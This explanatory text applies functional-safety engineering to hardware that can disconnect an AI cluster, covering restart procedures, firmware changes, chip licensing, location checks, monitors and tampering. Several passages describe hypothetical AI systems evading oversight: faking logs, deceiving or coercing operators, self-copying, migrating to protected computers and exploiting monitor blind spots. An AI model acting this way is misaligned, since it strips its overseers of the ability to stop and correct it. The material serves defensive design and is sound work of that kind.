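If the holding current stops while the disconnect unit's controller reboots, every reboot disconnects the cluster. The designer could add a small circuit to keep the breaker closed for the few seconds a reboot takes, but the unit couldn't respond to a stop command during that time. The circuit would also need its own time limit in case the controller fails to restart. The specification requires a response within two seconds, which leaves little time for such a circuit to hold the breaker closed.

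### A safe restart in order

IEC 61508 does not set out one complete restart procedure, but the rules described so far suggest an order. For the reactor after a high-pressure trip, it might be:

1. **Find the cause.** The staff discover that a cooling pump has failed and repair it. If they can't find a cause, they should test the pressure transmitter before they call the trip a false alarm.
2. **Test the hardware.** The controller runs its self-tests, and a technician compares the transmitter with a second gauge.
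3. **Verify the software and settings.** Someone checks the program version and the 10 bar limit against the approved record, since a colleague may have raised the limit while looking for the fault.
4. **Keep the outputs safe.** The feed valve stays shut through all of these checks, even if the controller reboots. Before the reset, someone confirms that it is really shut.
5. **Reset.** An authorised person who has seen the results releases the latch. The valve stays shut until an operator gives the start command.
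6. **Check the function.** With a hand valve closed upstream, technicians open the feed valve, simulate a high pressure and time the closure. They then reset the trip again and open the hand valve.
7. **Record it.** The record includes the cause, the checks, the times and the name of the person who authorised the reset.

The functional check isn't always necessary. A real trip is itself a test, so a second test adds little if the log shows that the valve closed in under five seconds and nobody has repaired or adjusted the trip system since. The check is essential after any repair or change to the trip system.

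The record also shows whether demands come more often than the designers assumed.

### When a firmware change requires renewed validation

Software updates usually involve a reboot, so a different program may be running the safety function after a restart. *Firmware* is software that the manufacturer builds into a device and the user can't modify. The 2025 draft requires a company to identify every version uniquely, authorise and document each change, and make sure that versions that must work together match. According to The 61508 Association, a modification needs the same level of competence as the original design.

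Engineers begin with an *impact analysis* to work out what a change could affect. If the change could affect a safety function, they repeat the lifecycle from the earliest phase affected and validate the result. For software, they can revalidate the complete system or do a regression validation, which repeats the tests the change might have affected.

Suppose a technician replaces the disconnect unit's failed controller with an identical one and installs the approved firmware. The design hasn't changed, so a functional check is enough. If the manufacturer corrects the timer that mistook electrical noise for a pulse, the loss-of-signal function must be validated again. If the owner changes the time limit from ten seconds to thirty, the code stays the same but the safety function changes, so the engineers have to return to the hazard analysis. A corrected spelling mistake on the display may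 need no validation, but someone has to confirm that it affects nothing else.

A new firmware version also falls outside the certificate until the certifier has reviewed the change.

### Faults that grow with running time

Some software becomes more dangerous the longer it runs. On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot missile battery should have intercepted it. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. An error in its tracking calculation had grown throughout that time, so the battery searched for the Scud in the wrong place.

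The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer cut the number off after 24 bits, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds per count. In 100 hours, the clock counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error grew to about 0.34 seconds. Bad.Technology's *Patriot Missile Floating-Point Bug Misses Incoming Scud, 28 US Soldiers Killed* gives the exact figure as 0.3433 seconds, in which a Scud travelling at roughly 2,000 metres per second covers 687 metres.

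The error grew in proportion to running time, and a reboot reset it to zero. Rebooting every eight hours would have kept the error to about 55 metres. The Army had warned Patriot users that very long running times could cause a problem, but did not say how long was too long. GAO notes that nobody had expected the system to run continuously for long periods. Corrected software existed by 16 February but reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

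An earlier software change had also contributed. The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 that programmers had introduced a more accurate time conversion in some parts of the program but not in others. If every part had used the same inaccurate time, most of the error would have cancelled out. A thorough impact analysis might have found the parts the programmers had missed.

The Boeing 787 had a different timing fault. In an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to aircraft operators, the FAA (2015) warned that a 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating current. A software counter in the generator control units would overflow and put them into failsafe mode. The counter probably ticks 100 times a second and has room for 2³¹ ticks, since it would then overflow after 248.6 days. The directive required operators to switch off the electrical power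 at least every 120 days. The procedure took about an hour, according to AVweb's *FAA Mandates 787 Electrical Reboots*.

Redundancy would not have helped. The aircraft has four main generator control units, and SC Media's *FAA* explains that the danger arose if all four had been powered up at the same time. They would then reach the limit together, an extreme common cause failure. Each unit would enter "failsafe" mode, but losing all the generators in flight is unsafe for the aircraft.

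In 2017, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a similar order for the Airbus A350-941. Some of the aircraft's electronic systems could lose contact with its data network after 149 hours of continuous power, so operators had to power-cycle the aircraft on the ground before it reached that limit. In 2020, the FAA ordered further power cycling on the 787 because a function that detects out-of-date flight data could fail after 51 days.

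### Scheduled reboots as a safety measure

Regulators treated the original 787 power cycle as a stopgap. The 2015 directive called it an "interim action", according to SC Media. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the power cycle with a requirement to install new generator software. That directive took effect on 20 November 2018 and covered 55 US-registered aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *Software update to address 787 AC power glitch*. Airbus also produced new software that ended the need to power cycle the A350.

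A stopgap can still be effective if people know exactly what to do. The 787 operators were legally required to complete a maintenance task within a set number of days, while the Patriot crews received only a vague warning.

Scheduled reboots may also be worthwhile when there is no known defect. Suppose the manufacturer's longest test of the disconnect unit's controller ran for 60 days. A controller that runs for a year between services spends most of that year past the tested duration. Rebooting it every month keeps each run within that duration and gives faults such as slow memory leaks less time to build up. Each reboot also runs any self-tests that work only at start-up.

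Twelve one-minute reboots a year would leave the unit unavailable for about 0.00002 of the time, which is small compared with a PFD of 0.0065. The larger risks are that the controller comes back with the wrong settings, or that staff bridge the breaker to keep the cluster connected and forget to remove the bridge. If the unit has two controllers, staff should reboot them on different days so that their running times are never the same.

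Assessors should give a scheduled reboot some credit as a safety measure if it is in the specification and someone is responsible for doing it. It doesn't replace a proof test, because it won't reveal a stuck breaker. When the reboot compensates for a known defect, assessors should accept it only with a tested reboot interval and a date for fixing the defect.

### Reconnecting the AI cluster

None of these standards specifies who may reconnect an AI cluster. The machinery rules suggest that it should be someone who can tell whether the danger has passed, which may not be the person who runs the cluster. One possible arrangement is:

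| Why the unit disconnected | What staff establish first | Who authorises the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | The reason for it, and whether that reason still applies | The person who gave the command, or their superior |
| Lost supervisory signal | Whether the control room withheld the signal or the line failed | The control room's shift leader |
| Power failure in the unit | Whether anyone sent a stop command during the outage | The control room's shift leader |
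| Detected fault in the unit | Whether the repaired unit passes a proof test | The engineer responsible for the unit, with the shift leader |

Suppose the control room stops the cluster because a training run is behaving unexpectedly. The unit opens the breaker and the relay, then latches in that state. Technicians read its log, check that both contacts opened within two seconds, and compare the firmware version and the ten-second limit with the approved record. The person who gave the stop command then decides whether the reason for the stop has been resolved. If that person agrees to a reset, the control room gives the technician on site a one-time code, which works only with a key in the unit's switch. Neither the technician nor the control room can reset the unit alone, and the cluster has no connection to the switch.

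The reset leaves the cluster off. If anyone has repaired or adjusted the unit, the technicians open an isolating switch between the breaker and the computers, close the breaker, interrupt the supervisory signal and check that the breaker opens again. They check the relay in the same way, with the outside data line unplugged. After another reset, they can restart the cluster.

Many clusters automatically resume interrupted jobs from the last saved copy when their computers come back online. Closing the breaker could therefore restart the training run that led to the stop, much as a machine might start moving when someone releases its emergency stop. Staff should put that job on hold before the shutdown if they have time. Otherwise, they should start the storage and management computers first and remove the job from the queue. They should close the network relay last, with a separate command.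 Until then, the cluster has power and is no longer in its specified safe state, so someone has to supervise it.

A failure of the unit's own power supply also disconnects the cluster, even without a stop command, and it needs a different procedure. When the power returns, the controller must start in the tripped state and stay there, even if it receives healthy pulses immediately. Its self-tests should check the stored settings, because a dead backup battery could have reset the time limit to a factory value such as sixty seconds. The technician also has to ask the control room whether anyone sent a stop command during the outage, because the receiver could not have recorded one without power.

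An automatic reset when the signal returns would be a poor choice for this unit, although IEC 61511 would allow one in a process plant if the specification included it. The unit can't distinguish a repaired line from a signal that the control room stopped on purpose and someone elsewhere restored. The owner may still want an automatic reset so that a brief fault on the line doesn't waste hours of computing. A second signal line over a different route would prevent many of these needless stops and still leave every reconnection to a person.

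## Hardware that could stop or limit an AI system

The disconnect unit acts on a cluster from outside, using a breaker and a relay. Other proposals put the control inside the AI chips, where it could limit how much computing a chip does, which country it runs in, and who can authorize its use. Some of this hardware is on sale today, and some exists only in papers.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four grades of maturity. A mechanism is *currently deployable* if a working prototype or product exists, and *near-term* if it needs engineering but no basic research. It *requires R&D* if it is technically plausible but has no working prototype, and it is *speculative* if it is only a concept. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade.

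Policy papers rarely describe these mechanisms in the form that IEC 61508 requires for a safety function. The table puts the main kinds in that form, with illustrative time limits. *Attestation*, in the last row, is a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about its identity, configuration and software.

| Hardware | Safety function | Safe state | What a test could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
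| Power disconnect | On a valid stop command, open the cluster's power supply within two seconds. | The computers have no power | Voltage on the computers' side of the breaker |
| Network disconnect | On a valid stop command, open every data link out of the cluster within two seconds. | No data enters or leaves | Whether test messages get through on each link |
| Chip-to-chip limit | Keep traffic between an authorised group of chips and all other chips below 1 GB per second. | The group can't join a larger cluster | The fastest transfer that testers can achieve across the boundary |
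| Chip licence | When a chip's licence expires, stop its AI computation. | The chip is idle, or too slow to do harm | The speed of a sample chip after expiry, and its response to a copied licence |
| Usage limit | When a chip has done its permitted number of operations, stop it. | The chip is idle | The chip's count after a calculation of known size |
| Location lock | When a chip can't prove that it is in a permitted region, stop it. | The chip is idle | The measured position of a chip whose true position the testers know |
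| Attestation module | When the hardware can't prove that it is running approved software, send a stop command. | Depends on what the command stops | The response to deliberately altered software |

### Cutting the power

Many American computer rooms already have a control that cuts their power, usually called *emergency power-off* (EPO). Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that US states adopt, calls for a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in an information technology room, along with the room's dedicated ventilation. The control is typically a covered button near an exit. It exists mainly for fires, so that firefighters can enter without touching live equipment and the ventilation doesn't spread smoke.

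The code requires an emergency power off (EPO) system to disconnect the backup batteries from their load as well as cut the mains, so that the computers stop. An AI disconnect would need to do the same.

An ordinary emergency power-off (EPO) circuit is less suitable in other ways. Many use a *shunt trip*, a coil that needs power to open the breaker. Designers like it because a loose wire won't shut down the room, but that wire can also disable the EPO without anyone noticing. The disconnect unit's breaker instead opens when the holding current stops. An ordinary EPO also has no safety integrity level (SIL), and anyone who reaches the button can press it.

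A large AI data centre may not have an EPO. Article 645 is optional, and a designer who follows the code's general wiring rules instead does not need one. Recent editions also let some critical facilities omit the EPO if they have trained staff on hand at all times and meet other conditions. Operators have a strong reason to use these exceptions, because one accidental press can shut down the whole room.

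Ansari's taxonomy has no entry for facility power disconnects. Breakers that open on a remote signal are ordinary products, so they would count as currently deployable by its criteria. A complete disconnect unit, with a receiver that authenticates commands and an assessed safety integrity level (SIL), would probably count as near-term.

### Cutting the network

A relay that cuts the data links stops a model from serving users or reaching other computers, but leaves the machines running. Investigators can then examine working memory, which a power cut would erase. A training run can also continue after the links are cut, so a network disconnect is enough when the danger is what the AI does to the outside world, but not when it is the training itself.

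The relay has to interrupt every link. Besides its main data lines, a cluster usually has a separate management network that technicians use to restart machines remotely, and a cooling controller may have its own cellular modem. A proof test that covers only the links on the wiring drawing would miss any link the drawing leaves out.

Chip-to-chip limits address the separate danger that someone assembles enough chips to train a very powerful model. Ansari traces the 1 GB per second figure to a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Ansari rates such a limit as speculative if built into the chips and near-term if external equipment imposes it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a report on a 2024 workshop, suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which could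 limit how many chips work together and help prove which chips took part in a training run.

Newer training methods need much less communication between chips, which weakens the case for these limits. According to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and the chips in one such run, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody has published an analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while allowing ordinary scientific computing, so an engineer writing the specification would have no good basis for the 1 GB figure or any other.

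### Licences and usage limits

A licensed chip holds a computing allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A signed licence from some authority tops up the allowance, and the chip halts when the allowance reaches zero. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip can't work without. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

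This protects well against random failure, because a few working blocks should be enough to stop the chip. But the blocks all have the same design, so one flaw in the licence check could defeat every block on every chip.

The licence period determines how quickly the authority can stop a cluster. If licences last a week and the authority refuses to renew them, the chips keep running for three and a half days on average. Hourly licences would cut this to half an hour. But an outage of more than an hour at the authority would then stop every chip that depends on it. Licences are therefore better suited to enforcing long-term rules than to emergency stops.

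The safe state also needs a closer definition. In one scheme from the research organisation RAND, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 such chips, which O'Gara and colleagues give as a typical size for frontier training, would still have the computing power of 1,000 unrestricted chips. That would severely slow a large training run but could be more than enough to run an existing dangerous model.

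Usage limits need a reliable count of operations. The H100 chip has counters, but its makers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a limit because firmware can access them. A limit must also total the operations across many chips and runs. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train, which a developer could in theory disguise as 58 separate runs of 10²² each, according to a RAND analysis.

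Ansari's taxonomy classes off-switches, hardware-enforced licences and on-chip metering as requiring R&D. By one estimate, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Remote disablement has a second, lower rating of "speculative" for political feasibility, because many countries would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign government could turn off.

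### Location checks and attestation

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted *landmark* server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the true distance is shorter. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer without moving the chip's signing key.

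Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough for location checks and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The software version is near-term, while a strongly tamper-resistant version requires R&D. Location checks are also central to the chip-security bills in the US Congress.

A location check alone is a sensor. A location lock adds the final element, which stops the chip if the check fails. This creates a new way to fail, because an honest owner whose internet connection breaks can't prove where the chip is. A grace period of a week would avoid most needless stops, but it would also let a smuggler use the chip for a week before the lock stopped it.

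Attestation, in which a chip produces signed reports that another processor can check, also serves as a sensor. The H100 supports this with keys fused into it at manufacture, and it accepts only signed firmware. Ansari rates commercial attestation of this kind as near-term. A version that could withstand a government with physical access to the chip requires R&D. Frontier training uses thousands of chips, but the H100's protected mode did not cover workloads spread over several. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would.

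Attestation can show which software is running, but not whether it is safe. If an approved model starts to behave dangerously, the signed attestation reports stay the same. Attestation would be more useful for checking the disconnect unit, because the control room could confirm the firmware version and the ten-second limit without sending a technician.

### Safe states for AI services

Switching off a research cluster costs money and some lost work, but it should not hurt anyone. Such a cluster can *fail off*. Other AI services may have to keep working, or hand over to something else before they stop, because people depend on them. The examples here are hypothetical:

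| Service | What a sudden power cut could do | A better safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Training run for research | Lose the work since the last saved copy | Off |
| Sorting emergency scans at a hospital | Delay treatment for the most urgent patients | Doctors sort the scans, and the AI's output no longer reaches them |
| Balancing supply and demand on a power grid | Leave the grid unbalanced, with a risk of blackouts | A conventional controller and human operators run the grid without the AI |
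| Controlling a robot that is carrying a load | Drop the load or block an exit | The load is on the ground and the robot has stopped |

*Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, argues that engineers should define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that withdrawing a robot's authorisation triggers the right response (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026). Hospitals and grid operators need the same kind of plan. Their safe state is one in which the AI no longer influences anything important and something else does its job.

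The replacement has to be ready when the AI stops. Doctors who have relied on the AI for years may be slow at sorting scans without it, so they should practise this regularly, much as technicians run regular proof tests.

One argument for making every cluster fail off is that data centres already suffer outages, so a hospital that can't cope without its AI service is in danger with or without a disconnect unit. This is a good reason to make customers plan for a loss of service. The hospital's plan needs a fallback that does not use the model at all. A common plan is to switch to a second data centre that runs the same model, but that data centre will stop too if the authorities want to stop the model everywhere.

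The reliability calculation also changes when people depend on the service. A burnt-out holding coil in the breaker was counted earlier as a safe failure, but if the cluster serves a hospital, the resulting shutdown could harm a patient. A second breaker in the supply line would make disconnection more reliable but would also roughly double the number of needless disconnections.

Process plants often deal with this conflict by *voting*. The disconnect unit could have three receivers and act only when two of them agree. It then fails to respond only if two receivers have hidden faults, which gives a PFD of about:

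PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

With the receiver's failure rate of 0.002 per year, yearly tests and a β of 10%, the PFD is about 0.0001, a tenth of that of one receiver. A single receiver that wrongly reports a stop command no longer disconnects the hospital.

A shared data centre is harder to deal with because a cloud provider may run a research job and a hospital service in the same hall, and the mix can change from hour to hour. One breaker for the whole hall therefore has no single safe state. The provider could give essential services a separate power supply and a slower shutdown, but an AI system trying to avoid shutdown would then have a reason to move to the protected computers. Those computers should run only a short list of named services and have no open path from the rest of the hall.

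### The Brown University paper on cutting power

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, published by the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University on 28 October 2026, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and lawfully cut off electricity to stop an AI system. They place grid disconnection last among six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly.

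| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer or deployer | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary network disconnection and cancelling of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers that the developer doesn't control |
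| 4. Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Somebody misses a connection, or the legal powers prove inadequate |
| 6. Disconnection from the grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

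The study concentrates on a moderately dangerous system because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a catastrophe. The system runs on hardware that the authorities can identify. In the study's example, a mid-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented computers. The AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments from them. It also feeds the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted model or the computers.

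Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause several of the six steps to fail at once, by deceiving or coercing the people in charge or by taking over the computers that carry the stop order. Such a common cause failure would reduce the redundancy that six steps provide. Suppose each of the first five steps fails one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all five would fail together once in 100,000 cases. If a tenth of each step's failures came from a cause that disabled every step, all five would fail together about once in 100 cases.

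The sixth step has a physical problem as well as legal ones. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Generators can run for as long as they have fuel, so the AI could continue to act long after the grid supply was cut.

These findings support placing the disconnect unit's breaker between the backup supply and the computers. They also suggest some further requirements:

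- In a rented hall, each tenant's computers need their own breaker. Otherwise, stopping one tenant means stopping all of them, and the operator will be more reluctant to act.
- The stop command needs its own line and its own controller, which the AI can't reach through the data centre's ordinary network.
- The people who give the command need some evidence that does not come from the cluster's logs, such as traffic measurements taken outside it.
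- The unit has to be in place before the emergency, including at sites that only run models. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect these sites to be smaller, more numerous and harder to find.

The study finds that if the companies involved don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts. A court order could overcome an operator's refusal at step 4, but getting one would take time. The disconnect unit needs two seconds after it receives a command, so nearly all of the delay would come before the command was sent.

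Colgan and colleagues criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Disconnect hardware would help with carrying it out, since a judge could order one specific action at one known place. The supervisory signal could also reduce the dependence on a cooperative operator. If an outside authority ran the control room, it could stop the cluster by withholding the signal, provided the law allowed this and the operator had not bypassed the unit.

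No disconnect would be enough to stop an AI that can copy itself to other computers faster than people can detect it and order a disconnection. The study acknowledges this limit and notes that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device. A disconnect is therefore most useful while the authorities still know where all the copies are.

### An AI model as the detector

The disconnect unit's specification covers only what happens after a valid stop command or a lost signal, so people still have to detect danger. They can't review everything a large cluster does, so an owner might want an AI monitor to watch it and send the stop command. The monitor would then be part of the safety function, like the pressure transmitter on the reactor, and its mistakes would count towards the PFD.

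With one breaker and the network relay, the unit has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0075. The monitor would have to miss fewer than one dangerous event in 400 to keep the whole function's PFD below 0.01, the limit for Safety Integrity Level (SIL) 2.

Existing classifiers fall well short of this even at recognising AI training, which is probably much easier than deciding whether an AI is behaving dangerously. Ansari reports that machine-learning classifiers can recognise training from measurements such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy. If all the errors were misses, the function's PFD would be 0.05 + 0.0075 = 0.0575, which is only SIL 1, and the monitor would account for 87% of that PFD. The 95% figure also comes from settings where nobody was trying to fool the classifier.

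A developer could try to prove by testing that the monitor's miss rate is below one in 400. Catching all of about 480 independent test cases would give 70% confidence in that claim. Running 480 tests is easy, but the cases would have to resemble the dangerous events the monitor will face, and there are few real examples to draw on.

The monitor's misses are also systematic failures, so a second copy of the same model would tend to miss the same patterns of behaviour. An AI system that found one of these patterns could keep using it.

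False alarms also cause problems. A monitor that checks a million actions a day and wrongly flags one in a million would disconnect the cluster about once a day, so the owner would soon ask a person to confirm each alarm. The safety function would then depend on that person, whose usual risk reduction factor of about ten would limit it to the threshold of SIL 1.

A more cautious design would let the monitor interrupt the supervisory signal but would not let it send the signal, block a person's stop command or reset the unit. The owner would claim no risk reduction for the monitor when calculating the probability of failure on demand (PFD). If the monitor missed something, the cluster would still have its other protections, as long as staff had not stopped paying attention because they trusted the monitor. A fixed limit on outgoing traffic, measured at the network relay, could be another trigger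 and needs no AI.

### AI in the functional safety standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 has very little on AI. Part 3 lists AI as a technique for correcting faults in software, makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to 4. A developer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice. This entry does not directly cover a neural network that detects dangerous behaviour, but it would be hard for such a network to meet the rest of Part 3. The standard calls for developers to specify what software should do and trace each requirement through the design, whereas a neural network gets most of its behaviour from training data.

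IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) have since worked on AI together. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements. It covers three situations:

- AI inside a safety function, such as the monitor described above.
- A safety function without AI that protects people from equipment under AI control.
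- AI that helps engineers to design a safety function.

A successor, the TS 22440 series, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it, according to ISO/IEC's description of the project. ISO/IEC's schedule shows the comment period on a committee draft of the third part closing in April 2026.

The disconnect unit belongs to the second situation, and the new series may fit it better than TR 5469. That 2024 report deals with AI-controlled equipment, and a cluster that runs a chatbot may not control any equipment. The new requirements cover any "system using AI technology", according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. Manufacturers would use the series together with a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508.

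The third edition of IEC 61508 will divide software into three *technology classes*. The definitions are new to the standard, and they appear to follow the scheme in TR 5469:

| Class | Meaning in TR 5469 | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Existing functional safety standards are sufficient | A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full |
| II | Existing standards are not sufficient, but additional methods can fill the gaps | A small neural network with a narrow, well-tested task |
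| III | No known set of methods is sufficient | A large language model that judges another model's behaviour |

The 2025 drafts treat class III differently. The draft of Part 1 applies the standard to class I, and to class II in combination with TS 22440, but leaves out class III. The scope of the draft of Part 3 lists all three classes, according to IEC's consultation text, but the wording there is garbled, so the inclusion of class III may be an editing mistake.

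A developer who wants a SIL for a function that relies on a large language model seems to have no way to claim one under the Part 1 wording, but could at least argue under the Part 3 wording that the software requirements apply. IEC's summaries of the changes do not settle the question. IEC mentions a clarification on AI and references to outside guidance for Part 1, and a separate annex with guidance on data-driven systems for Part 3. Until the final texts appear, a manufacturer should assume that the standard offers no route for class III.

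In a note in the draft of Part 1, IEC states that the concept of a SIL can apply to hardware that runs software of any class, including class III. This is reasonable, because a processor's parts wear out in the same way whatever program it runs. But if a supplier sells a processor suitable for SIL 3 functions, a buyer might assume that the AI monitor running on it is equally dependable, even though the monitor could miss a danger while the processor carries out every calculation correctly.

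The manufacturer of the disconnect unit can avoid these difficulties by keeping AI out of the receiver and the controller. The AI is then only in the equipment under control, and assessors can judge the unit's own software under the ordinary requirements of Part 3.

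## Tampering and the inspection of AI data centres

The failure figures for the disconnect unit cover only accidental failures, such as welded contacts, a stuck transistor, or a bypass that a technician forgot to remove. These are no more likely in the week when someone sends a stop command, but a person who wants the cluster to keep running can choose that week to disable the unit.

### Why a SIL does not cover deliberate interference

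A PFD is an average over time. It equals the chance of failure in an emergency only if faults and emergencies are unrelated. Let q be the probability that someone has deliberately disabled the unit by the time a stop command arrives. The probability of failure is then:

q + (1 − q) × PFD

The one-breaker unit has a PFD of 0.0065. If q is 5%, a figure assumed for illustration, the unit fails on about 5.6% of stop commands, which is only in the SIL 1 band. The usual ways of making the unit more dependable, such as adding a second breaker or testing every three months instead of every year, each reduce this only to 5.2%.

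Engineers also have no good way to estimate q. They can estimate λ from the records of many similar devices because corroded contacts behave much the same from year to year. But attackers change their methods when one stops working, so a clean record is weak evidence that the next attempt will fail.

Inspectors of AI data centres have to treat the owner as a possible source of interference, along with employees, outside attackers and perhaps the AI itself. The owner of an AI cluster may lose a lot of money whenever the disconnect unit acts, while other people bear most of the harm if it doesn't. The owner of a chemical reactor, by contrast, normally wants the pressure trip to work, since an explosion would destroy the plant.

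IEC 61508 deals with malice only briefly. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter, collects the relevant clauses of the 2010 edition. Engineers have to consider malevolent and unauthorised action when they identify hazards. If such action is reasonably foreseeable, they should analyse the security threats, and if they find any, they should analyse the system's vulnerabilities and specify security requirements. The safety manual has to describe any security measures the manufacturer has taken. Part 2, which covers hardware, does not mention security. The chapter concludes that the standard requires no specific action to improve security. IEC 61508 also does not specify how strong the protection against a threat has to be.

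The third edition keeps this division of labour. IEC's 2025 draft calls protective measures "essential" if an assessment finds a foreseeable cybersecurity risk, but it leaves the measures themselves to the IEC 62443 series on industrial security.

Other safety standards vary in how they address security. IEC 61511, for process plants, requires a security risk assessment, a design that can withstand the risks identified, and access protection for functions such as bypassing. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a specification on the security of machine controls, covers intentional malicious acts but excludes rewiring, swapped components and physical bypasses, the acts that would most worry an inspector of the disconnect unit. The OPC Foundation leaves security out of the compliance tests for its safety communication specification because it assumes the underlying mechanisms are already secure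 enough. It requires a separate threat and risk analysis of the finished application.

### Evidence, resistance and response

People often call hardware "tamper-proof" when they mean something weaker. O'Gara and colleagues reserve the word for measures that no relevant attacker has the ability or budget to defeat. They define three weaker properties, which the disconnect unit's cabinet could have in any combination:

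- *Tamper evidence* does not prevent interference, but an inspector can notice it quickly and cheaply afterwards. A numbered seal across the cabinet door is an example.
- *Tamper resistance* makes interference too expensive for some attackers, though not for all of them. A thick steel cabinet with a good lock does this.
- *Tamper response* is an automatic reaction to detected interference. A sensor on the door might alert the control room, or the receiver might erase its cryptographic keys.

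How useful a seal is depends on whether the attacker minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues use a scale of attackers from an earlier paper. It runs from those who spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, through those who spend heavily but still want to stay hidden, to those who don't care who finds out. A seal can deter the first two kinds if someone checks it, but it won't deter an owner of the third kind, who can cut it in front of the inspector.

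Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard even against governments. A state laboratory could alter a single chip, but altering thousands one by one is implausible, and tamper evidence only requires that an attack leave traces an inspector can find later. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious danger, because one change to a design or a production line could affect every chip. The argument for tamper evidence is good for rules on slow activities, such as training a large model over several months. It is weaker for an emergency stop, because finding a broken seal a month later does not remedy a failed stop command.

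Tamper response acts immediately but has drawbacks. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. If a data centre has 1,000 sealed server enclosures and each gives a false alarm once every 50 years on average, the site will have 20 a year, or about one every 18 days. The enclosures also have to let out heat from the AI chips, and they keep technicians away from hardware that needs repair.

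Tamper protection can also conflict with the safety function. Security engineers usually design a device to erase its keys when someone opens it, because losing a key does less harm than having it stolen. But if the disconnect unit's receiver erases its keys, it can no longer recognise a genuine stop command, so an attacker can disable the stop function by triggering the protection. The designer can avoid this by making the unit trip whenever it erases its keys, but then anyone who can force the door can shut down the cluster, which would be unacceptable if it serves a hospital. An alarm and a guard who arrives within minutes may be better there. IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), which gives guidance on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, includes a trade-off analysis between safety and security for such decisions.

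### Certificates for security

Three certification schemes cover parts of this problem. FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for *cryptographic modules*, the components that store keys and check signatures. The disconnect unit's receiver would contain one. The manufacturer pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, as in functional safety, but a joint American and Canadian government programme reviews the laboratory's report and decides whether to issue the certificate. Certificates normally stay active for five years.

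The standard has four levels. In outline, the physical requirements for hardware are:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, with no special protection against tampering |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as seals or an opaque coating |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of unprotected keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, with erasure of the keys, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

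Certification at Level 3 or 4 would be reasonable for a receiver in a building owned by a potential attacker. But the certificate covers only what is inside the module's boundary, so even a Level 4 module could check every command correctly while a cable carries power around the breaker.

The Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard that can cover nearly any IT product. The manufacturer lists the security properties it claims in a document called a *security target*. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product against that list, and a national authority issues the certificate. The seven *evaluation assurance levels* grade how thorough the evaluation was, so a high level may mean little for the buyer if the claims were modest. Some kinds of product have a shared list of requirements, called a *protection profile*, that makes certificates easier to compare, but there appears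 to be none for AI disconnect hardware.

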